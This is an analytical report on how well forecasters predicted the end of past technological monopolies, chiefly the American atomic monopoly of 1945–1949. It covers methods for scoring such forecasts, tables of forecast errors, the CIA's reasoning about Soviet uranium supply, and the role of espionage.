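# How long past technological monopolies lasted, compared with predictions

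## What a technological monopoly is and how to score a prediction of its end

A technological monopoly is the period in which only one country, alliance or organisation has a working version of a technology. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from July 1945 to August 1949. Countries and organisations have also held monopolies or near-monopolies in jet engines, hydrogen bombs, strong cryptography (codes that an eavesdropper cannot break in practice) and stealth aircraft, which radar has trouble detecting. People now ask how long the leading developers of artificial intelligence will stay ahead.

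Whoever holds a technological monopoly has to plan around a guess about how long it will last. The historian Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that in 1945 American officials asked "How much time do we have?" because their choices about diplomacy, deployments and demobilisation depended on the answer. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) asks how long any advantage would last from the Pentagon's plan for a new generation of weapons technology, which would cost at least $18 billion in its first five years. A leader who expects a monopoly to last twenty years has no plan for losing it after four, while one who underestimates how long it will last may rush, or bargain away something it could have kept.

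The leader is the first to have the technology, and a follower is a rival trying to obtain it. The leader's lead, which is also the follower's lag, is the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same capability. A lead can last for decades after the monopoly ends. For example, a follower that builds its first jet engine ends the monopoly, but its engine may still be fifteen years behind the best.

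A technological advantage can end while the monopoly continues. Brow found the end of the American stealth advantage hard to date. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft in March 1999, but Brow settled on 2002 because of the air defences that China and Russia had begun to build. Neither the shootdown nor the air defences gave anyone else a stealth aircraft, so the American monopoly continued. Brow also insists on specifying whom the advantage is over, since it will last longer against a small state than against a rival with similar resources.

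### Choosing the end point

The end point is the event that counts as the end of a monopoly. Gordin calls the ambiguity that results from leaving it undefined "the problem of specification". A forecast that the Soviet Union would "have the bomb" in five years could refer to the basic information, a working reactor, the production of nuclear fuel, a first test, a sizable stockpile, or the means to strike American cities, and most forecasters did not say which they meant.

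Forecasts of other technologies have the same defect. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) cites a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 was right, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then was wrong.

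An invented case shows how much the choice matters. Country A first tests a new missile in January 1950, and that day a forecaster says that A's monopoly will last ten years. Country B later follows.

| What country B does | Date | Length of A's monopoly | The ten-year forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests its first missile | January 1954 | 4 years | 6 years too long |
| Puts its first unit into service | January 1958 | 8 years | 2 years too long |
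| Has enough missiles to matter in a war | January 1961 | 11 years | 1 year too short |
| Matches A's missiles in performance and numbers | January 1965 | 15 years | 5 years too short |

The history is the same in every row, yet different readers could cite this forecaster as a warning against either complacency or alarm.

For nuclear weapons, the usual end point is the follower's first test, and Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, gives good reasons to keep it. A successful test is usually public, has a specific date, and is hard to dispute. But a country can test a bomb before it has a usable arsenal. After its tests of May 1998, India needed at least another year of work before it could credibly claim even a force that it could assemble in an emergency. The first test can also be too late a marker, because a country can build a working bomb without one.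 The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. Many analysts have therefore chosen an earlier end point, the day a country has enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) for one bomb.

A forecast about North Korea can be scored against dates at least thirteen years apart, depending on which of the two markers is used. In November 1993, American intelligence judged from the country's plutonium that it more likely than not already had one or two weapons. In 2004 an interviewer asked Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whether North Korea had weapons or only the material for them. "What's the difference?" he replied. The first test came in 2006 and probably yielded less than one kiloton, a result so poor that Hymans still counted North Korea as a state without nuclear weapons that year.

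Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, also chose an early marker for military technology in general. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge 81 forecasts for the year 2020, and counted a technology as available once somebody had built the actual system and qualified it in tests. They rejected the extent of fielding because armies often wait for a military need before they field a technology, and a forecast about technology should not be marked wrong for that reason.

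The first successful test is a good default end point for a monopoly on a bomb, because one test changes the politics at once. For an aircraft, entry into service is the better default, because a lone prototype cannot fight. If the forecaster specified an end point, it replaces either default. If the wording is vague and the forecast is too long by one end point and too short by another, the only fair option is to report both results.

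### Months and ratios

The forecast error is the actual duration minus the predicted one, in months, so a negative error means the monopoly ended sooner than predicted. Mullins applied the same kind of signed error to long-range forecasts on subjects from energy to population.

An error of twelve months means little without the length of the forecast, so this report also gives a ratio. It divides the time the monopoly actually had left on the day of the forecast by the time the forecaster said it had left. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, 0.5 means the monopoly had half as long left as the forecaster said, and 2 means it had twice as long.

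For country B, the end point here is entry into service in January 1958. In January 1952 an analyst predicts January 1960, which is 96 months away. The actual time left is 72 months, so the error is −24 months and the ratio is 0.75. In January 1957 a second analyst, with five more years of evidence, predicts January 1959, which is 24 months away. The actual time left is 12 months, so the error is −12 months and the ratio is 0.5. The second forecast has a smaller error in months, but it was a worse judgement of the time left because it was further off in proportion.

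The ratio has to count time from the day of the forecast. If it counted from the start of the monopoly in 1950, the 1957 forecast would score 96 months divided by 108, or 0.89, and most of that credit would be for years that had already passed by then.

Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. The 1952 forecast, which had an allowance of 29 months, passes that test, while the 1957 forecast, which had only seven months, fails it. Long forecasts have done badly even with an allowance that grows with their length. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that of nine attributes, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Kott and Perconti report success rates of 38 to 39% for forecasts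 of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

Mullins's later study of 423 forecasts, all looking ten years ahead or more, found no difference in accuracy between long horizons and very long ones. It also found that the forecasts were as likely to put the event too early as too late. So if predictions about monopolies are consistently too early or consistently too late, long-range forecasting itself is probably not the reason. The study is a weak baseline, though. Muehlhauser, who commissioned it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found its results hard to learn from, partly because so many of the old forecasts were imprecise.

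Averaging the ratios would be a mistake. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price and scored them by several common measures. On one of these, the distance of this same ratio from 1, a forecaster who always named the same high number beat a statistician who knew the process generating the prices. This happened because a prediction that is too high gives a ratio between 0 and 1, so the miss can never exceed 1, while a prediction that is too low can give a ratio of 20. Reading the ratio as a factor corrects this by making 0.5 and 2 misses of equal size. Gneiting cites medical statisticians who judge survival forecasts this way, counting a prediction of two months to live as reasonably accurate if death comes between about one month and four.

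### Ranges, probable dates and earliest dates

Forecasters rarely say what their date stands for. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, use a simulated factory product whose time to failure has a long tail of late failures. If we read their months as years, the same curve can represent an analyst's belief about when a monopoly will end. The most probable time is 5 years away, the median, with even odds on either side, is 5.7 years, and the average is 6.0. There is a 10% chance that the end comes within 3.2 years, and a 50% chance that it comes between 4.2 and 7.4 years from now. The analyst could honestly report any of these figures, but no single scoring rule can score them all fairly.

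The absolute error in months is a sound score for a median prediction, because forecasters get the best average score by reporting their true median. An unlabeled date is best treated as a median too, though a miss of a few months may arise only because the forecaster meant something other than a median.

A "most probable date" is harder to score. Taggart and colleagues note that no scoring rule always makes it best for forecasters to name the date they think most likely. The nearest substitute, which Gneiting describes, is to fix a window around the date and count the prediction as a hit if the event fell inside it and a miss otherwise. A reasonable window runs from half to twice the predicted time remaining.

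A score for range forecasts has to penalize width, or the safest forecast would be "between one year and a hundred". *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) explains that the standard score is the length of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a range with an even chance of being right, the version in Taggart and colleagues is a quarter of the width plus the distance of any miss, and lower is better. If a monopoly lasts 4 years, the forecast "5 to 10 years" scores 15 months for its width plus 12 for its miss, or 27 in total. The forecast "3 to 20 years" contains the answer but scores 51 months because of its width.

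That calculation requires the forecaster's confidence level, which historical forecasts rarely include. Muehlhauser complains that long-range forecasts either omit it or use words such as "possibly" and "likely", which different people take to mean very different odds. Without a stated confidence level, one can still report whether the monopoly ended within the predicted range, how wide that range was, and by how many months any prediction missed.

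An "earliest possible date" is a warning, and taken literally it is wrong only if the monopoly ends sooner. If it is read more loosely, as a date with a one in ten chance of being too late, each month by which the monopoly ends before the date adds nine times as much to the penalty as each month by which it ends after. In September 1948, the American Central Intelligence Agency gave both an earliest and a probable date for the Soviet bomb, three years apart, so the size of its error depends on which date is scored.

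Some monopolies have not ended yet, and scoring only the finished ones would favor forecasters who always predict an early end. When Taggart and colleagues stopped their simulation after four months and scored only the 21% of products that had already failed, a forecaster who habitually predicted failure too early scored better than one whose forecasts were correct. The remedy is to cap both the predicted and actual end dates at the day of scoring. If a monopoly is still running when scored in December 2026, a prediction that it would end in December 2020 has an error of at least +72 months, and a prediction of 2030 has no error so far.

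### What could lengthen or shorten a monopoly

Much of what a follower needs is knowledge, which it can get in several ways. It can steal the leader's designs and results through espionage. Published science may already contain the principles, leaving the leader only the engineering to keep secret. The follower's own people may discover the same idea independently. The leader may also sell or license the technology, for money or to help an ally.

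The demonstration effect is the help a follower gets from knowing that something can be done. Brow quotes the stealth engineer Alan Brown, who said secrecy should also deny a rival "the knowledge that a problem has been solved". That knowledge is hard to keep secret, because using a weapon reveals it.

A follower that has the designs can still be held back by a lack of tacit knowledge or physical inputs. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, so a stolen blueprint may not be enough to make the part. Physical inputs are the scarce materials, machines or plants that the technology needs, such as uranium or advanced chips. The effects of these causes do not simply add up. For example, espionage that saves two years of design work does not help a follower that has to spend those two years waiting for uranium.

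Forecasters have to guess at the follower's effort as well as at the technology. That effort is the money, people and priority the follower gives to catching up, and one government decision can change it.

Rivals may also make no effort to copy a technology. Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts some 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. Fourteen of the 31 therefore explored a programme but never launched one. A monopoly can last for decades because rivals have no use for the technology, rely on an ally who has it, or find a cheaper way to counter it. The length of such a monopoly is poor evidence that the technology was hard to copy.

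## Predictions of a Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union exploded its first at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted 49 months. Scientists from Britain and Canada had helped to build the American bomb, but the American government controlled it. As Gordin recounts, American forecasters concentrated on the Soviet Union because no other state seemed to have both the motive and the resources to build one. Their estimates of how long it would take ranged from two years to never.

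### What generals, scientists and politicians predicted

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, gave three different forecasts in the autumn of 1945. On 28 September he told a War Department meeting that the Soviets would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems, or 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace. On 9 October he told a House committee that another great power would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how "all-out" it went. On 29 November he told a Senate committee that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20, if they worked in complete secrecy. He admitted that he might be wrong, but thought the true figure might be 40 or 50 years.

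Groves had asked American industry how long the Soviets would need. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) describes a meeting on 1 June 1945 at which the government's Interim Committee on atomic policy questioned executives of the firms that had built the American plants. The president of DuPont said that his company had taken 27 months to build the plutonium works at Hanford, and that the Soviets would need at least four or five years even if they had the basic plans. A vice-president of Union Carbide estimated that they would need ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium, but as little as three if they obtained the details by espionage or other means. These estimates were for single plants, and the shorter ones assumed that the Soviets had help. Groves nevertheless grew more confident that the Soviets would need over a decade to build a bomb. In June 1948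 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that ten years would not be enough even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

Another reason, which he could not give in public, was that an Anglo-American trust under his direction had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. He also doubted that the Soviet system could produce people with the courage to make the necessary mistakes. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, argued similarly in 1949 that a dictatorship could order great sacrifices but was badly suited to pioneering work.

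Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought more highly of them. Leo Szilard, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years to build a bomb. In 1946 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and Frederick Seitz published an estimate of five years, after considering incentives, scientific talent, industry, starting point and access to uranium. Senator Arthur Vandenberg made the shortest forecast, writing in December 1945 that the Soviets could build one "in perhaps two years". The following April he wrote that the secret would probably last no more than five years.

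The forecasts did not get shorter as the years passed. In April 1948 Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, wrote that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", which is too vague to score. He later called it "a bad guess". Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory that built the first reactor, told a reporter that spring that the Soviets would need at least four years, and that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. In November William Laurence, the journalist who had accompanied the Nagasaki mission, predicted that the monopoly would last about four more years.

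### The official estimate

The first US national estimate of when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb appeared on 31 October 1946. It was one paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons by the Office of Reports and Estimates, the analytical branch of the organisation that became the CIA in 1947. According to this paragraph, the Soviets would probably bring a bomb "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953 (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). On 1 June 1947 a report on the Soviet programme gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb.

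Gordin argues that the Air Force favoured an early date for the first Soviet bomb because it would be the service delivering atomic bombs, while the Navy, which had reason to fear that the bomb would make it obsolete, favoured a later one. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in April 1947 Naval Intelligence put the earliest Soviet weapon at 1952. That was two years later than the earliest date in the national estimate, but Groves and Oppenheimer then still thought the Soviets were a decade away.

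In a memorandum of 15 December 1947, the CIA judged that a Soviet bomb was almost certainly impossible before 1951 and doubtful before 1953, and said it could not estimate a probable date. A director of intelligence objected that such an optimistic finding would lull readers into a feeling of security, according to Northrup and Rock's account of how the Air Force detected the Soviet test.

The next revision, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), was a memorandum to President Truman dated 6 July. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a first bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission all concurred, so the Air Force accepted 1953 even if it preferred another date. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, using much the same reasoning about uranium,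 forecast a bomb by January 1951.

The CIA repeated its estimates of mid-1950 and mid-1953 in a report issued on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. The public heard a similar prediction. *Russia Cannot Make Atomic Bombs Until 1952, Is Claim* (1949), published in New Zealand's *Greymouth Evening Star* on 3 August, quoted the science correspondent of the *New York Times*. An American weather aircraft detected fallout from the test on 3 September, but the CIA's analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date in a paper issued on 20 September, according to declassified records (Burr 2009). Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September.

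The table compares the main forecasts with the date of the first Soviet test, giving the error in months and the ratio of actual to predicted time left. If a forecast gives only a year, the date used is 1 January, or 31 December for the last year of a range. The Bethe and Seitz forecast is counted from the middle of 1946.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb | Error in months | Ratio |
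|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 5 years with a major effort | −13 | 0.78 |
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | −37 to −73 | 0.56 to 0.39 |
| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | −13 to −193 | 0.78 to 0.19 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | −26 | 0.64 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | −135 to −195 | 0.25 to 0.19 |
| Vandenberg | December 1945 | 2 years | +21 | 1.86 |
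| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | about −22 | about 0.63 |
| Office of Reports and Estimates | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | −4 to −52 | 0.89 to 0.39 |
| Naval Intelligence | April 1947 | 1952 at the earliest | −28 | 0.50 |
| CIA | December 1947 | 1951 at the earliest | −16 | 0.56 |
| Compton | May 1948 | 4 years at the earliest | −32 | 0.33 |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest | −10 | 0.58 |
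| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1953 most probable | −46 | 0.23 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | −16 | 0.45 |
| Laurence | November 1948 | about 4 years | −38 | 0.20 |
| CIA | August 1949 | mid-1953 most probable | −46 | below 0.01 |

Vandenberg's first guess is the only one here that predicted too early an end to the monopoly. On one reading, Groves's September forecast was more accurate than his reputation suggests. The Soviets did make a major effort, and if the five years he allowed for one included the three he allowed for the science, his forecast was 13 months too late. He then revised his estimate away from five years twice in two months.

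The "most probable" date that the CIA gave in July 1948 also fails the looser standard, which requires the actual time to be between half and twice the predicted time. That range began at the start of 1951, after the first Soviet bomb test. Szilard's forecast and that of Bethe and Seitz would both have met this standard.

### How the analysts reached 1950 and 1953

The analysts had hoped to follow the Soviet programme through published papers, but Soviet security soon made that impossible, so they used the American timetable instead. The June 1947 report assumed that the Soviets had at most just started a very small reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942, and that in the worst case they would now proceed at the American pace. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that first reactor to the Trinity test, so on these assumptions the earliest Soviet test would come in January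 1950.

American experience fitted the Soviet work from first reactor to first bomb test very well, although Steury concludes that it did not provide a valid timetable. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, writes in the memoir *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946. Adding the American interval to that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the Soviet test. One match could be luck, but it suggests that the analysts' earliest date for a Soviet bomb, mid-1950, was wrong mostly because they had the reactor's starting date wrong. In 1948 and 1949 they still believed that it had started in the middle or second half of 1947, and Lowenhaupt calls that belief crucial to their earliest date.

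Analysts added the three years before the "most probable" date largely because they expected the Soviets to be short of uranium ore. Pre-war geological surveys showed no high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. The United States had ore containing 50% uranium or more, while the Soviets had to use some with as little as 1 or 2%. The Anglo-American trust was buying up foreign supplies, and from April 1946 Western export controls covered equipment such as vacuum pumps. Analysts thought the ore shortage cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from captured German scientists or from spying. Steury adds that they made no allowance for the advantage of knowing for certain that a bomb could work.

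In the summer of 1948 the CIA learned that the Soviets had more uranium than it had supposed, and told Truman so in the July memorandum. It raised its maximum estimate of bomb production to 20 bombs in 1955 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950. It also moved up the earliest date for a first bomb, from 1951 to mid-1950. But the most probable date was mid-1953, no earlier than the December memorandum had implied by calling a bomb before 1953 doubtful. If scarce uranium was the main reason to expect a delay, this news should have brought the most probable date closer too.

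### The calcium from Bitterfeld

Better evidence about uranium came from a chemical plant in the Soviet zone of Germany. The kind of reactor the Soviets needed runs on very pure uranium metal, which can be made by reacting a uranium compound with calcium. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant, at Bitterfeld, reported that it had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the report and put the full Soviet requirement at 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled for purity.

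The analysts checked whether so much calcium could have a non-atomic use. American firms made only three to five tons a year for such uses. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of a less pure metal for radio tubes, along with alloys for railway bearings, but German industry had never needed nearly this much distilled calcium. A source inside the plant then supplied documents showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German specialists were producing uranium. By the end of that year an American laboratory had analysed samples and found them pure enough for atomic work.

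Thirty tons of calcium a month implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal. In the June 1947 report, analysts accepted that the calcium pointed to two plutonium-producing reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, but argued that the Soviets could not supply them because they had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. At 60 tons a month, that would have lasted less than four years. The survey of Soviet ore conflicted with the count of Soviet purchases, and the analysts kept the survey and concluded that the programme was going badly. Lowenhaupt calls it "hubris" that nobody considered that the Soviets might be planning with full engineering information and that the ore estimate might be too low.

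The calcium and ore evidence still conflicted two years later. By mid-1949 the stock of distilled calcium had reached 680 tons, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimate allowed for 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible. The estimators compromised by assuming one large reactor instead of two.

The calcium weakened the reason for expecting a three-year delay after the earliest date, but analysts could not have used it to predict a test in August 1949. It was better evidence of the programme's size than of its timing, and a first bomb needs only one reactor.

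They missed a second clue in the same shipments. A reactor of this type needs a moderator to slow neutrons down, and the practical choices were graphite and heavy water. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the CIA knew that the Soviets could make heavy water on a large scale but not that they had chosen graphite for their plutonium reactor. A State Department note with the estimate of 1 July 1949 reported definite proof that the Soviets had begun a large programme to produce heavy water. It added that if they used heavy water alone, they could not have fuel for a bomb before mid-1951. The note did not rule out graphite, but said there were not even low-grade rumours of the Soviets making or buying any that was pure enough.

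Yet the Soviets were demanding calcium with less than one part per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons. A heavy-water reactor tolerates many more impurities than a graphite one, so the specification suggested a graphite reactor. Lowenhaupt thinks the analysts overlooked this because the Americans, once they had learned to make very pure uranium, used it in both kinds of reactor and assumed that the Soviets might do the same.

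Steury offers explanations less damning than hubris. Most of the analysts were scientists, who may have trusted a geological survey more than a spy. The Office of Reports and Estimates was also busy with Berlin, Italy and Soviet intentions in general, and none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb. A month after the test, however, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to the agency's director of an "almost total failure" and blamed estimates of uranium supply that depended entirely on geological reasoning.

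### How wrong were the experts?

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter estimates were closer to the truth. Groves fits this pattern well, but Bethe fits it less well, since he knew as much as anyone about the design of the bomb and still said five years. The estimates seem to have depended on which secrets a person knew. The physicists thought the hard part was the physics, which Soviet physicists could obviously do. Groves thought it was the industry and the ore, and he alone knew how much of the ore he had bought.

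Gordin does not give the physicists much credit for their closer predictions, because ore and industry were indeed what slowed the Soviets most. In his account, Groves mistakenly judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal circumstances, when Stalin could force it to put the bomb first regardless of the harm to civilians.

His second explanation is that people went on saying "five years" as time passed, although a five-year forecast made in 1945 should have become one year by 1949. The dates from different forecasters support this. Five years meant 1951 to Bethe and Seitz in 1946, 1952 to Naval Intelligence in 1947 and mid-1953 to the CIA in 1948. The CIA's own forecasts followed a different pattern, because its 1946 range already ended in 1953. Over the next two years its analysts came to favour the late end of that range, and they kept to it as the date approached.

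The forecasters who predicted five years also agreed less than they appeared to, because they meant different things by having the bomb. Groves separated the science from the industrial work, the 1946 estimate referred to a "stage of production", and the 1948 memorandum referred to a completed first bomb. Gordin argues that the repeated number reassured people who would have disagreed if they had compared their reasons.

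In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist York writes that most American atomic scientists estimated at the end of the war that the Soviets would need four or five years to build a bomb. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. It was a surprise in 1949 because many officials had forgotten the experts' estimates or had never known them, and because a Soviet bomb did not fit the general view of the country as technologically backward.

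York's figure makes the early estimates look slightly more accurate than they were. Szilard said six years, and an estimate of five years from 1946 meant 1951. But other evidence also shows that people forgot the early estimates. Houghton quotes a *New York Times* article of November 1947 in which the paper's military editor, Hanson Baldwin, reported "a dramatic change in attitude" among officials. Baldwin wrote that atomic scientists had kept telling the public in 1945 that the Soviets would catch up in a few years, and that the government now knew better. Bush likewise wrote in 1949 that the common estimate had grown longer since just after the war. The early estimates were roughly right, and people with more information and more time replaced them with less accurate ones.

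The CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, also defended the agency, telling a congressional committee in October 1949 that it had been wrong by only "a few months", meaning the ten months between the test and mid-1950. The committee's chairman responded by reading out the other date, mid-1953. Fay (2014), in *The only completely safe course*, takes a position closer to Hillenkoetter's, arguing that an intelligence estimate sets out possible outcomes and is not a prediction, and that a range of 1950 to 1953 gave policymakers ample information for planning. This is a fair criticism of the policymakers, who went on planning as if the monopoly would last. It is a weaker defence of the estimate, because the bomb arrived before the range began and the CIA had told the President that even mid-1950 was only a remote possibility.

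## Why the atomic monopoly ended after four years

The Soviet project could go only as fast as its plutonium production. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the work, started an experimental reactor in Moscow in December 1946. Reactor A, a much larger one in the Urals, began making plutonium in June 1948, and a plant beside it delivered the first separated plutonium in February 1949. Metalworkers finished the two plutonium hemispheres at the beginning of August, and the Soviets tested the bomb within a month. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001) takes these dates from Russian histories of the project. The dates are useful for checking claims about why the Soviets were quick, because help in making plutonium brought the test forward, while help with other work did so only if that work would otherwise have finished after the plutonium.

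### What the spies passed on

Soviet intelligence learned of the British work first. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report, in which a committee of British physicists had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Moscow did nothing with it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, Nuclear Museum, 2018). Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. Kurchatov read the MAUD report that autumn and judged a bomb much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that Britain remained Moscow's main source for a couple of years.

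According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the Soviet programme received two important facts in March 1943, possibly from Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist on the British programme. The first was that a reactor could run on natural uranium. Soviet physicists had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, which they calculated would need enriched uranium, and they had no way of making it. Once they knew that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, they almost immediately worked out the right layout, a lattice of uranium lumps inside the moderator. The second fact was that such a reactor would make plutonium, a new element that could replace enriched uranium in a bomb and was much easier to purify.

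By July 1943 Kurchatov had gone through 237 American reports, including 55 on the chemistry of uranium and 29 on graphite reactors. Ord attributes them to a physicist code-named Perseus. Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015) is more cautious, because historians still disagree about whether Perseus was a real spy, a hoax or a mistranslation.

Fuchs moved to the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944 and told the Soviets about a problem they could not have found themselves, since they had no plutonium to test. Some atoms in reactor-made plutonium split spontaneously, and the neutrons they release can start the chain reaction too early. A gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of nuclear fuel into another, is too slow to prevent this. The Americans solved the problem with implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides.

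Others at Los Alamos also described implosion to the Soviets. Ord says Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, gave a detailed account in October 1944, but Ord's list of what the Soviets learned dates the idea's arrival to March 1945. In September 1945 David Greenglass, a machinist, described the explosive charges and the initiator, which starts the chain reaction. Fuchs sent a very detailed description of the whole bomb a month later. Historians did not identify a fourth spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, until 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

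Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his information came from, so he suggested ideas in seminars and proposed promising lines of research, which the physicists then carried out themselves, according to a summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). His colleagues credited him with remarkable intuition. Kurchatov also feared that some of the material had been fabricated to mislead him, and his staff tested it. Confirming the description of the American bomb took extensive experiments and calculations.

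Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, the chief weapon designer, then decided to copy the American plutonium bomb. Khariton told Holloway that they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. He later wrote that, with so much depending on the first test, any other choice would have been "simply flippant". Stalin and his aides also doubted that Soviet scientists could produce an original design. Project veterans said that Beria had a list of how each scientist would be punished if the test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

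The Soviets would have preferred to build a simpler uranium bomb, but their plants produced no weapons-grade uranium until 1951. Their first bomb therefore had to use plutonium, which required implosion.

### How much time espionage saved

Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years, but the low and high estimates refer to different things. Shamberg, citing Russian publications, reports that copying the American design saved one year. The historian Richard Rhodes estimated two years. According to Ord, Rhodes based this mainly on the Soviets' learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the American government published the information. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) also mentions estimates of about two years, for all the Western informants together.

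There is a good case for a smaller figure. The Soviets knew about plutonium 29 months early, but for most of that time they could do little with the knowledge. Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists. The estimate of a year saved on design may also be too high. The weapons laboratory at Sarov began its research in the spring of 1947, more than two years before the plutonium was ready, so an original design might have taken longer without delaying the test by the same amount. Wellerstein thinks the saving is hard to quantify because the Soviets repeated all the work, and he points out that most of the effort in building a bomb goes into making the nuclear fuel. The spies supplied some information about making the fuel, but the Soviets had to work out most of the process themselves.

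The case for a larger figure rests on implosion. Without Fuchs, the Soviets would probably have discovered the problem of early ignition only when they had reactor-made plutonium to measure. They isolated their first milligrams of it in about 1947. On that timeline, they would have started on the hardest part of the design about two years later than they did.

The largest estimate of the time that spying saved the Soviets concerns Melita Norwood, a British communist who passed on technical information about reactors. A biography, which History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* calls controversial, credits her with saving five years. If so, the first Soviet test would have come in 1954 without her. That is hard to believe, because other spies had supplied so much on reactors and the Americans published an outline of theirs in 1945. The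 lower half of the usual range of estimates fits the dates best, because production work held up the test and the spies helped least with that.

### Uranium

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. The Anglo-American trust already held 97% of the known supply or, by Ord's count, about 90% of the high-grade ore. Soviet uranium mining employed only 565 workers that April, and donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore down from the Pamir Mountains.

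The Americans also tried to keep German uranium out of Soviet hands. They bombed a plant north of Berlin that had made uranium metal, and removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone. They missed another 100 tons, which Khariton and the physicist Isaak Kikoin found in the town of Neustadt. This was more than enough for the experimental reactor, which used 45 tons of uranium. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the find had saved a year in building that reactor. Ord says the year was saved on the first plutonium production reactor, but Holloway and Shamberg both connect the German uranium with the experimental one.

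Mines in Eastern Europe supplied most of what came next. They delivered 60 tons of uranium in 1946, and Shamberg gives these figures for the following years:

| Year | Central Asia (tons of uranium) | Eastern Europe (tons of uranium) |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 |

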